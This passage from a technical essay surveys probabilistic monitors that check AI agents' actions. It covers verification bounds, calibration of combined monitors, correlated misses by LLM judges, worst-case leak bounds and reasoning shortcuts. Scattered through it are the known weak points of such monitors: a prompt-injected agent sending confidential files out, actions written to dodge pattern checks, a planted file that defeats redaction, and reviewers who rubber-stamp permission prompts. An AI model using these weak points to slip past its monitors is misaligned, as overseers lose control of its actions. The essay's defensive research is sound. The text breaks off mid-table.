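*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different source of error: small changes to the input, such as the pixels of an image. The method joins the neural network and the compiled circuit into a single graph of arithmetic operations. Existing software for verifying neural networks can then compute lower and upper bounds on the final probability that hold for every input within a distance ε of the original.

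The fast version of this calculation carries a range through each operation instead of a single number. Suppose the permitted changes could move "external" between 0.4 and 0.6, "confidential" between 0.7 and 0.9, and "credentials" between 0.5 and 0.7:

1. "Not confidential" is between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. "Not confidential and credentials" is between 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
3. Adding "confidential" gives a range of 0.75 to 1.11.
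4. Multiplying by "external" gives a range of 0.30 to 0.67.

The correct range is 0.34 to 0.58. The calculation gives too wide a range because it sets the probability of "confidential" to 0.9 in step 3 and 0.7 in step 1, which can't both be true. It even produces a probability above 1. Cerutti and colleagues solved the same problem with covariances. Here, however, the computed range always contains the correct one, so it can only be too wide.

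Finding the exact range is harder. Manginas and colleagues note that the highest and lowest values occur when each fact is at one end of its range, but n facts have 2ⁿ combinations of ends. The problem remains NP-hard in general even after compilation. The email policy is an easy exception because every fact can only raise the violation probability. A policy in which the same fact forbids one action and excuses another lacks this property.

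The fast calculation's caution made it slightly less precise than a version that found the exact range for the circuit when both were tested on adding handwritten digits. (Both used the fast method for the neural network.) With changes of up to 0.001, the fast version confirmed that 76.7% of five-digit problems would keep the correct answer, compared with 78.3% for the exact version. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact version couldn't finish any five-digit problem within three days, so the small loss of precision is clearly worth it.

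A second experiment used dashcam images. One network detected red lights and cars in front, another chose between braking and accelerating, and the rules required the vehicle to brake for either obstacle. The check took about 0.09 seconds per image. For pixel changes of up to 0.00001, it guaranteed that the probability of obeying the rules stayed above 0.5 for 96.8% of the images. This fell to 82.6% for changes of 0.0001 and to zero for changes of 0.001. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet cover changes large enough to matter on a road, although a change of 0.001 might not actually cause a violation, because the calculated range may be too wide.

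It would be even harder to apply to a monitor that reads text. The networks in the driving experiment had six layers each, far fewer than a language model has. An attacker who paraphrases a document also makes many changes at once, none of them a small change to a number.

A stable answer can still be wrong. A model would pass this test perfectly if it gave every file a 0.01 probability of being confidential, or if it had learned the wrong meaning of "confidential" and applied it consistently. The circuit also multiplies the ends of the ranges as it would single probabilities, so the bounds don't account for facts that tend to occur together.

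### Conditions for combining calibrated monitors

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give conditions under which a product of calibrated probabilities is itself calibrated, which the two methods so far do not provide. They study robots and vehicles whose controllers are provably safe if certain assumptions hold, such as sufficiently accurate sensors. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and the system multiplies these estimates to get the confidence that the safety guarantee applies.

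They measure calibration in three ways: by ECE, by the maximum calibration error (the largest gap at any score), and by a new measure, the conservative calibration error (CCE). The CCE is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the true frequency:

$$\mathrm{CCE} = \max_{p}\,\big[\,p - P(\text{assumption holds} \mid \text{confidence} = p)\,\big]$$

A monitor is conservative if this measure is zero or less, meaning the monitor never overstates safety. The other two measures count overstated and understated safety equally.

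Let M₁ and M₂ be the confidences in two assumptions, and let e₁ and e₂ be the maximum calibration errors of the two monitors. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the ECE of the product is at most

$$\max\Big[\,4e_1e_2,\;\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\Big]$$

The proof requires three conditions:

- Among cases with the same combined confidence, whether one assumption holds is independent of whether the other does.
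- Once a monitor's own confidence is known, the combined confidence adds no information about its assumption.
- Knowing the combined confidence doesn't make the individual confidences more variable.

The example with the outside lawyers breaks the first condition because confidential files and external recipients always go together. Both probabilities are always 0.5 and perfectly calibrated, so every term in the formula is zero. This would imply that the product is calibrated too, but it is miscalibrated.

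Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is modest. If each confidence has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a calibration error of at most 0.05, the bound on the ECE of the product is 0.19. The variance term remains even for perfectly calibrated monitors, because the first condition refers only to the product, and different pairs of confidences can have the same product, such as 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.9.

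The guarantee on conservatism is weaker still. If the combined confidence x is larger than both errors, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). When both errors are zero, this bound is x². A combined confidence of 0.9 then guarantees a probability of only 0.81, so the risk could be as high as 0.19 when the monitor reports 0.1. With errors of 0.05, it could be as high as 0.28. These proofs cover two monitors, and Ruchkin and colleagues leave larger numbers to future work.

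They tested the approach on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill, and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and has a fin that sometimes gets stuck. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of each confidence as a prediction of safety.

| Confidence based on | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.239 |
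| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | 0.079 |

Multiplying the confidences roughly halved the error for the car. For the underwater vehicle, the product was no better than the first monitor alone, given how much the results varied between runs. Logistic regression did best or tied for best on both systems, but it needs data in which both monitors and both assumptions are recorded together. Such data would also reveal a dependence between them.

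Ruchkin and colleagues then adjusted the individual monitors to be more cautious. For the underwater vehicle, this made the product conservative, lowering its CCE from 0.18 to −0.08, but raised the ECE from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the CCE hardly changed, because one monitor became less cautious exactly when its confidence was above 90%. Making each monitor more cautious on average therefore doesn't guarantee that their combined confidence will be more cautious.

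They report that the first condition was approximately true in both simulations, and expect it to err on the safe side unless the assumptions fail for a common reason. A successful prompt injection is such a reason, because an attacker who controls the agent will choose both an external recipient and a confidential file. The two facts then occur together far more often than in ordinary emails, so multiplying their probabilities underestimates the risk during an attack, when the monitor is most needed.

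### A predicate missing from the policy

Suppose the agent creates a public link to the confidential file instead of emailing it. The email policy refers only to recipients, and a link has none, so "external" is false and the violation probability is exactly zero.

None of these methods would reveal the problem. The slope for "the link is public" is zero because the predicate doesn't appear in the formula. The predicate has no beta distribution, so it adds nothing to the margin of error. Manginas and colleagues' bounds would both be zero if a program had determined that there was no recipient. Perfectly calibrated estimates of every fact in the policy would not change the result either.

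Ruchkin and colleagues address this problem by requiring that the monitored assumptions be sufficient for safety. If they are, a bound on the CCE for the assumptions also bounds the CCE for safety. If the assumptions fail, the system may still be safe, as happened in 18% of cases for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle, but this only makes the monitor too cautious. They establish sufficiency by formal verification, using equations for how the vehicle moves. A company has no such equations for everything an agent might do with a file, so it can't prove that an action that complies with the policy is harmless.

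The monitor's operator can estimate how often the policy misses harmful actions by having people review a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. The reviewers must judge whether each action did harm, not whether it broke a written rule. If they find no harmful action among 300, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of allowed actions that are harmful. This bound includes the combined effect of mistakes about facts, dependence between them and missing predicates. It applies only to the kinds of action the agent was taking when the sample was collected, and only if the reviewers recognise harm.

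## Can the risk be bounded without assuming that errors are independent?

Suppose an agent has to remove personal data from files before sending them, and its redaction tool misses something in a fraction p = 10% of files. The agent runs the tool twice to be safe. If the two runs failed independently, only p² = 1% of files would still contain personal data. But a tool that overlooks an oddly formatted phone number will overlook it again, so the risk stays at p = 10%.

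Solko-Breslin and colleagues use this example to argue that it is unsafe for a monitor to assume errors are independent. They compute an upper bound on the violation probability without that assumption. For two runs of the same tool, ProbLog would also give the right answer if the developer wrote one "redaction fails" fact and used it for both runs. Cases are harder when errors overlap only partly, as when two different models check the same file.

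### Checks that fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 labelled agent actions, including 560 that a monitor should block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Each misses | Both miss | If independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 10.5% |
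| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

In the worst case, the joint miss rate of two checks equals the smaller of their individual miss rates, because both can't miss an action more often than the better one does. Assuming independence understates the joint miss rate of the two judges almost fivefold. The same assumption is nearly right for the patterns and a judge, where the worst case overstates the rate eightfold.

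These rates count handing an action to a human as a catch. When Yang counted it as a miss, two judges together protected about as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while the patterns and one judge together protected about as well as 1.9 to 2.1. However, nobody had designed the test actions to evade these checks. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

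Shared errors arise partly because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang estimates that difficult cases explain between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the measure of difficulty.

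Choosing the second model from another company may not reduce shared errors much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each 91–93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Frontier models from different providers shared errors about as strongly as models from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap between models from the same developer, but also that more accurate models share more of their errors.

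Errors overlapped much less when Hossain and colleagues paired frontier models with small open-weight ones (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were only about 65% accurate.

### Fréchet bounds

The worst-case column in the table is an instance of the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any two events, however they depend on each other. If A and B have probabilities a and b, then

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

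$$\max(a,b) \;\le\; P(A \text{ or } B) \;\le\; \min(1,\,a+b)$$

The lower bound on "and" follows because the probability that at least one event occurs cannot exceed 1. If two events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, which sum to 1.5, the probability that both occur must be at least 0.5.

In the email policy, the file is confidential with probability 0.8 and contains credentials with probability 0.6, so the probability that at least one of these is true is between 0.8 and 1. The recipient is external with probability 0.5. The probability of a violation is therefore between 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.30 and min(0.5, 1) = 0.50, compared with 0.46 under independence. It is 0.50 if every email to an external recipient carries a confidential file. It is 0.30 if only confidential files contain credentials and every file that isn't confidential goes to an external recipient.

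Dependence can therefore change the decision only if the blocking threshold is between 0.30 and 0.50. Whether or not the errors are independent, the monitor should block the email at a threshold of 0.1 and allow it at any threshold above 0.5.

The bound depends on the order of the calculation. Under the policy's original wording, each of the two rules applies with a probability of at most 0.5, and the bound for "or" adds these limits to give 1. This upper bound is sound but useless, because the calculation does not use the fact that both rules need an external recipient. To get the tightest bound, a monitor has to consider all the facts together.

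Assuming independence is most dangerous when a violation requires several rare facts at once. If two facts each have a probability of 0.01, the assumption gives 0.0001 for both being true, but the correct value could be 100 times higher. If either fact is enough for a violation, the assumption can barely underestimate the risk, because it gives 0.0199 and the upper bound is 0.02. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplified medical program in which heart disease depends on several signs that tend to occur together. For a patient with chest pain, assuming independence gives a 0.07% probability of heart disease, while using the stated dependence gives 1.5% to 2.1%.

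### Following sensitive data through a run

Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to whole agent runs. In their main example, an agent prepares a file for an outside vendor with four commands:

1. It redacts `a.txt` and saves the result as `i1.txt`.
2. It joins `b.txt` and the redacted file into a new file, `i2.txt`.
3. It copies the joined file to `res.txt`.
4. It sends `res.txt` to the vendor.

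A developer assigns each command one of five rules that determine whether its output is sensitive:

| Type of command | When the output is sensitive |
|---|---|
| Propagate (such as copying) | The input is sensitive |
| Merge | Either input is sensitive |
| Declassify (such as redacting) | The input is sensitive and the redaction fails |
| Create clean | Never |
| Create tainted | Always |

As the agent works, the monitor adds the matching rules to a program in Datalog, a logic language that resembles ProbLog's but is simpler. In this example, a classifier has estimated how likely each original file is to be sensitive, and past tests provide the tool's failure rate:

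```
0.9::sensitive(a).
0.2::sensitive(b).
0.1::redact_fail.
sensitive(i1) :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
sensitive(i2) :- sensitive(i1).
sensitive(i2) :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(res) :- sensitive(i2).
```

Before the agent sends `res.txt`, the monitor calculates how likely the file is to be sensitive. If the errors are independent, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

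In the worst case, the redaction fails only on sensitive files, so the redacted file is sensitive with probability min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. These failures occur only when `b.txt` is harmless, so the two risks never overlap and their probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks at 0.3 or above would block the file in the worst case but allow it if the errors were independent.

The difference is small here, but it grows quickly if a leak requires several safeguards to fail. With five safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a risk of 0.00001, while the worst case is still 0.1.

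### The exact worst case

Working through the rules one at a time gave the right worst case for this run, but for the email policy it gave 1 instead of 0.50. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore define the worst case as an optimisation problem over all possible worlds. Each world x gets an unknown probability μ(x), and the program looks for the values that make the total probability of the unsafe worlds as high as possible:

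$$R^{*} = \max_{\mu} \sum_{x \text{ unsafe}} \mu(x)$$

The values have to meet four conditions:

- No world has a negative probability.
- The probabilities of all worlds add up to 1.
- Worlds that break a rule have probability 0, such as one in which the copy is sensitive but the original is not.
- For each original fact, the worlds in which it is true have a total probability within the range that the engineer measured.

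The fourth condition allows a range because a test usually gives limits on a failure rate, not an exact value. The problem does not specify how the facts depend on each other, so the answer covers every possible dependence.

This is a linear program, since the unknowns are only added and multiplied by fixed numbers, and standard software can solve it exactly. For the email, the program has eight unknowns and gives 0.50 under either wording of the policy. But each extra uncertain fact doubles the number of worlds, so the calculation soon takes too long for an agent that is waiting to act.

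### A smaller problem that can only overestimate

To save time, Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together, rather than the probability of every whole world. For 20 facts, including those that the rules derive, this reduces 1,048,576 unknowns to a table with 231 different entries.

The rules still fit into this smaller problem because any rule with many conditions can be split into two-input steps. The probability of "and" is the joint probability of the two inputs, and the probability of "or" is the sum of their individual probabilities minus the joint probability.

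The entries must also be consistent with each other. The method requires the table to be positive semidefinite, which means that the average square of any weighted sum of the facts can't be negative. For example, three facts with a probability of 0.5 each can't all exclude one another, because their probabilities would add up to 1.5. The Fréchet bounds allow this when applied to each pair separately, but the condition on the whole table rules it out.

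Maximising the risk under these conditions is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. The proof that it never underestimates the worst case is short:

1. Take any real probability distribution that fits the measured facts and the rules.
2. Its single and pairwise probabilities form a table that meets all the conditions.
3. The program therefore considers every real distribution, along with some tables that no real distribution could produce.
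4. A maximum over this larger set can't be lower than the exact worst case.

The extra tables can make the bound too high. In the redaction example, the matrix condition alone allows a joint probability of 0.18 for "`a.txt` is sensitive" and "the redaction fails", although the correct maximum is 0.1. With only the constraints that Solko-Breslin and colleagues list, the bound for the outgoing file would be about 0.50 instead of 0.300. Adding the Fréchet bounds for every pair restores 0.300 and keeps the proof valid. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' software probably includes something similar, because their experimental results are very close to the exact worst case.

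### Using what is known about dependence

A developer often knows how some facts are related, for example that files in the same folder may contain the same sensitive data. Wang and colleagues built Praline, a version of Datalog in which a developer can state such knowledge by writing conditional probabilities, such as `0.7::credentials | confidential`, and by grouping facts into correlation classes. Facts in the same class may depend on each other in any way that fits the stated probabilities, while facts in different classes are independent.

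Praline can compute the exact range by optimising over the joint probabilities within each class, but this is often too slow. Its faster method has three steps:

1. Determine whether each pair of facts is positively correlated, negatively correlated, independent or of unknown dependence.
2. Work upward through the rules, using the bounds for the relevant kind of dependence.
3. Move both ends of the range inward for as long as a constraint solver can prove that the part cut off contains no possible answer. Stop when each end is within a chosen distance of the exact value.

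In step 2, Praline uses these bounds:

| Dependence | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b) | max(a, b) to min(1, a + b) |
| Positive | ab to min(a, b) | max(a, b) to a + b − ab |
| Negative | max(0, a + b − 1) to ab | a + b − ab to min(1, a + b) |

Even a little knowledge narrows the range for the email considerably:

| What the developer knows | Violation probability |
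|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| The recipient is independent of the file's contents | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Also, confidential files are more likely to contain credentials | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Also, exactly 70% of confidential files contain credentials | 0.42 |

In the third row, the answer under independence is the upper bound, so assuming independence is not always risky. When a policy depends on whether *any* of several positively correlated facts is true, assuming independence overestimates the probability.

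On 12 test programs for which Wang and colleagues could compute the exact ranges, Praline's average error at each end was less than 0.002. Half of their 30 programs took less than a second, but the largest, with about 200,000 nodes, took 24 minutes. Some correlation classes contained hundreds of facts, too many to treat exactly, so Praline used looser bounds that were still sound.

### What the experiments measured

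Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared four methods: their semidefinite program, Praline, Monte Carlo sampling under independence, and a deterministic monitor that rounds each fact to true or false at a local threshold. They used three sets of tasks:

- 197 runs from Intercode, a benchmark of shell commands, to which they added a final step that shares the output.
- 377 runs from ATBench, a set of agent records that already include sending data outside.
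- Six analyses from Wang and colleagues' tests, which look for secret data that cryptographic software leaks through side channels such as power use.

*Security* is the share of violations that the monitor blocked, and *utility* is the share of its blocks that were justified. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, the results were as follows, with security first:

| Method | Intercode | ATBench | Side channels |
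|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Praline | 100% / 97.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Monte Carlo | 70.2% / 100% | 91.9% / 100% | 81.0% / 100% |
| Local thresholds | 70.2% / 100% | 95.0% / 100% | 14.3% / 100% |

The semidefinite program also had 100% security at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. Its only unnecessary blocks were on ATBench at 0.8, where its utility was 98.3%. It took an average of 0.22 seconds on Intercode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. It was slower on the side-channel tasks, at 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.33. Praline's lower utility on Intercode came from runs in which it reached the 15-second limit and returned a loose bound.

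These figures measure how tight the methods' bounds are, not how well calibrated they are or how well they predict real leaks. For Intercode and ATBench, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifiers' probability ranges and the redaction failure rates at random. They then counted a run as a violation if its exact worst-case probability was above the threshold, so a run that Monte Carlo sampling missed might not have leaked anything. A perfect score means that a method's bound was always on the same side of the threshold as the exact worst case.

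The comparison also makes independence look worse than it is. In the main experiment, the sampling method drew each probability at random from its permitted range, while the worst case could use the top of the range. In a second experiment on Intercode, the sampling method also used the top of the range:

| Threshold | Security with random values | Security with highest values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 95.8% |
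| 0.5 | 70.2% | 83.0% |
| 0.8 | 63.6% | 93.9% |

Sampling's choice of probabilities, not its assumption of independence, thus explains most of the violations it missed at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. A developer who can't solve an optimisation problem at runtime could get much of the benefit by using cautious probabilities for the individual facts.

The second experiment also tested known correlations. When all input files were positively correlated and the redactions were independent, the sampling method overestimated the risk of merged files, and its utility at a threshold of 0.2 fell to 60.6%. The semidefinite program, which could account for the correlation, had a utility of 98.2%. But the published constraint for positive correlation still permits independence, so the program's worst-case risk should never fall below the sampling estimate, apart from random error. The experiment must therefore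 have required a stronger correlation than the formula does. A real monitor would gain this much only if its developer knew that the correlation was strong.

The Intercode and ATBench tests included only runs with at most 12 input facts and rules in total, because the exact calculation was infeasible for larger ones. On such small runs, a monitor could solve the exact linear program instead of approximating it. The side-channel tasks are the only evidence for larger problems. On those tasks, the semidefinite program matched Praline's accuracy but took almost six times as long.

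### Where the bound stops being useful

On long runs, the bound tends toward 1. Suppose an agent merges 20 files, each with a 0.05 probability of being sensitive. If the classifier's errors all concern the same kind of data, the probability that the merged file is sensitive could be as low as 0.05. Under independence it is 0.64, and in the worst case it is 1. With a threshold of 0.1, merging three such files is enough to trigger a block. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that any method without assumptions about dependence has this problem, however precisely it solves the optimisation.

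If the agent redacts the merged file just before sending it, the bound drops back to at most 0.1, whatever happened earlier, because a leak then requires the redaction to fail. This holds only if the redaction tool's measured failure rate also applies to long merged files. A second pass with the same tool doesn't lower the bound further.

A risk bound that is often too high causes unnecessary blocks, which delay work and can also weaken the human review meant to handle difficult cases. When a monitor can't reach a verdict, it usually sends the action to a person for approval, and people who see many such requests stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In its experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

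The bound also depends on the developer's description of each tool. Copying a file is easy to describe, but even the simple Intercode runs contained commands such as `xargs`, whose effect depends on the command it runs. Agents also write and execute their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance. If the developer's rules treat a script's output as clean when it contains confidential text, the monitor will report a bound of zero. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that future monitors could model scripts as the agent writes them and include uncertainty about those models in the calculation.

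The bound also assumes that an attacker can't change the tools' failure rates, though the threat model allows the attacker to know them. The bound covers any dependence between the facts, so it remains valid if an attacker makes unlikely facts occur together, but not if the attacker makes one of the facts more likely. For example, if a planted file always defeats the redaction tool, the worst case rises from 0.300 to 1.

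Even without an attacker, the individual bounds can be wrong. If a monitor combines ten Clopper–Pearson upper bounds, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. Using 99.5% confidence for each bound reduces that maximum to 5%, but makes every bound higher.

### A safe overestimate or a calibrated estimate?

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines a monitor as cautious if it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would. A threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is already accounts for a leak being much worse than a delayed email, so that difference alone is not a reason to choose a cautious monitor.

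Suppose again that a missed violation costs 9 units and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold is 0.1. The table shows what happens when a monitor misjudges 1,000 emails by the same amount in either direction:

| True probability | Monitor's number | Decision | Cost | Cost of the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Block | 950 | 450 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | Allow | 1,350 | 850 |

Both mistakes add 500 units. A developer who sets a low threshold because leaks are serious, and also uses a worst-case bound for the same reason, counts the seriousness of leaks twice.

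The better argument for a bound is that the dependence between facts may be unknown or under an attacker's control. A calibrated estimate needs labelled cases that show how often the facts occur together, and it stops being calibrated when somebody changes that pattern. An attacker who takes over an agent will send confidential files to external addresses, which is the pattern that gives the email its upper bound of 0.50. For ordinary work, where a company has thousands of past emails, a monitor that uses a calibrated estimate will block fewer harmless actions than one that uses the bound.

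A monitor can use both ends of the range to find out whether the choice matters. Minimising the risk in the linear program, instead of maximising it, gives the lower end. If both ends are above the threshold, the monitor should block the action, and if both are below, it should allow it. If the threshold is between them, the monitor needs more information. With a threshold of 0.4, the range of 0.30 to 0.50 doesn't settle what to do with the email, but looking up the recipient does. An internal recipient makes the violation probability zero, and an external one raises it to at least 0.30/0.5 = 0.6, whatever the dependence between the facts.

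## Can a monitor reach the right verdicts from the wrong facts?

The email monitor usually needs a neural model to judge whether a file is confidential and whether it contains credentials. A company may have no files labelled with these facts but thousands of past emails that reviewers marked as violations or harmless. The company could train the model through the rules, adjusting it until the calculated verdicts match the reviewers'. The resulting monitor can reach the right verdict on every email while misjudging the files.

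### Two predicates that can trade places

In the email policy, either "confidential" or "credentials" makes an email to an external recipient a violation. Suppose the trained model reports "credentials" for every confidential file and "confidential" for every file containing a password. The swap never changes a verdict, so no past email can reveal it. Swapping the two facts' probabilities, 0.8 and 0.6, also leaves the violation probability at 0.46, as does replacing them with 0.9 and 0.2.

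Then the company adds an exception that allows its outside law firm to receive confidential files, but not credentials. The monitor now blocks contracts addressed to the lawyers and lets passwords through, although the model hasn't changed. The audit record was wrong even before the exception, because it listed credentials as the reason for blocking a contract.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, say a model takes a reasoning shortcut when it makes accurate predictions that comply with the rules but attaches the wrong meaning to the predicates. Their main example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network confuses the two, the car still stops whenever it should. But if an ambulance reuses the network with a rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are pedestrians on the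 road.

A shortcut is harmless if the rules never change and nobody uses the individual facts. Neither is true of a typical monitor.

The number of possible shortcuts can be large. Suppose one network sees the recipient and the file together, so it could misread each of the eight combinations of the three facts in its own way. Three combinations are violations and five are not. The verdicts stay correct as long as the network reads every violation as some violation and every permitted email as some permitted email. Leaving out the one correct reading, that gives

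$$3^3 \times 5^5 - 1 = 84{,}374$$

shortcuts. If one network sees only the address and another sees only the file, 3³ − 1 = 26 remain. The file network has to read a file with neither property correctly, but it can read each of the other three combinations as any of the three. One of the 26 is the swap. Another reports both properties whenever a file has either.

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the combinations of facts in the training data, the training objective, and the range of readings the network can learn. More varied data sometimes helps. A network that learns to read handwritten digits only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. But no amount of data is enough for the email policy, because the two file predicates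 are interchangeable in every possible email.

### Does this happen to a prompted language model?

PL-Guard's language model judges each predicate from a description in ordinary words rather than learning it through the rules, so it can't pick up a swap from them. It may still misinterpret a predicate, for example by treating "confidential" as "contains personal data", and the verdict may still be right. But this is an ordinary labelling error, which a better description may fix.

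The problem returns when a developer uses verdicts to adjust how the model judges facts, most obviously by fine-tuning the model through the rules. It also returns when the developer fits a separate temperature for each predicate until the violation probabilities match the reviewers' verdicts, because many pairs of probabilities for the two file predicates fit equally well. Rewriting the questions until the verdicts improve has the same problem. SCOPE works this way, but it permits only changes that the policy's text supports, which limits how far a question can move from its intended meaning.

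A pretrained language model starts with roughly the right meaning of "confidential", which should make a complete swap unlikely, but the training objective doesn't penalise one. The shortcut experiments described here used networks that learned to read images through the rules, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would happen to a language model.

### Calibrated verdicts, uncalibrated facts

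Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured calibration separately for the final answers and for the facts behind them. They used four datasets. Two consist of sums of handwritten digits, with only selected pairs in the training data. Kandinsky contains patterns of coloured shapes, and BDD-OIA contains dashcam images from which the system has to predict which driving actions are safe.

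MNIST-Half, one of the digit datasets, uses the digits 0 to 4, and its training sums determine only the meaning of 0. The researchers tested DeepProbLog and two other systems: semantic loss, which uses the rules as a penalty during training, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. All three got at least 90% of the sums right while recognising fewer than half of the digits. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for sums and digits, with and without the researchers' method, BEARS.

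| System | Sums | Digits | Sums with BEARS | Digits with BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 2% | 69% | 9% | 37% |
| Semantic loss | 1% | 71% | 1% | 38% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 2% | 70% | 6% | 36% |

A developer who checked only DeepProbLog's sums would have found an ECE of 2% and had no reason to suspect that it was misreading the digits. The mistakes became visible on pairs of digits that were not in the training data, where accuracy on the sums fell almost to zero and their ECE rose to 92%.

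BEARS does not try to find the right meaning of a predicate. It aims to make the system uncertain wherever the training answers leave the meaning open. It trains several networks one after another, and network number t maximises

$$\log p_t(\text{correct answer}) \;+\; \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j\Big) \;+\; \gamma_2\, H(p_t)$$

In the last two terms, p_t is the network's distribution over the facts, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that the developer chooses. The first term rewards correct answers. The second measures how far the network's distribution is from the average of all the networks so far, and the third rewards uncertainty. The system then averages the networks' distributions.

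In the email example, one network might classify a contract as confidential and another as containing credentials. The average gives each classification a probability of 0.5, but the verdict stays certain because the email is a violation under either one. If all the networks agree about a fact, the average stays confident about it too.

BEARS roughly halved the ECE for digits to 37%, which is still poor. For DeepProbLog, it also raised the ECE for sums from 2% to 9%, so in a monitor it could make the facts better calibrated but the violation probability worse calibrated. On unfamiliar pairs, it cut DeepProbLog's ECE from 92% to 39% for sums and from 87% to 38% for digits. On the dashcam images, DeepProbLog predicted the actions with an F1 of 72% but the facts with an F1 of only 34%. BEARS reduced the ECE for those facts from 84% to 58%. Training time grows with each added network, although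 five to ten were enough in these experiments.

A developer can also use the added uncertainty to choose which cases to label. On Kandinsky, Marconato and colleagues began with ten labelled red squares and then requested labels for the objects the system was least certain about. With 50 requests, BEARS recognised over 90% of the facts correctly. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty.

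Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, replace the group of networks with a calculation. They take the set G of reversible relabellings that leave every answer unchanged, and average a single network's output over them:

$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1}c \mid x)$$

Here, x is the input and c is a combination of facts. If G contains only the swap and the correct reading, a file that the network reads as "confidential only" gets probability 0.5 for "confidential only" and 0.5 for "credentials only".

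They tested this on handwritten digits from 0 to 5, with training labels that distinguished only three groups: 0, 1–2 and 3–5. For the five digits that the network could confuse, the method reduced the ECE from 58.8% to 1.3%, compared with 10.2% for BEARS. Accuracy on the training labels stayed at 99.6%. The comparison favours the new method because it was given the exact set of relabellings, while BEARS had to learn the ambiguity through training.

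The system is well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.3%, but it can't distinguish a 1 from a 2. It gives each a probability of 0.5, like a monitor that reports 0.02 for every action. An even split can also be the wrong probability for a single fact. Suppose every flagged file has exactly one of the two properties, and 90% are confidential. A probability of 0.5 for "confidential" is then 0.4 too low, and the verdicts alone can't correct it.

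### Exactly one of two facts

A monitor can't pass this kind of uncertainty to ProbLog as two separate probabilities. Suppose the recipient is certainly external and the file certainly has exactly one of the two properties, with each equally likely. The email is then certainly a violation. But if the monitor enters 0.5 for each property as an independent fact, ProbLog spreads the probability over all four combinations:

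| Confidential | Credentials | Correct probability | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.25 |
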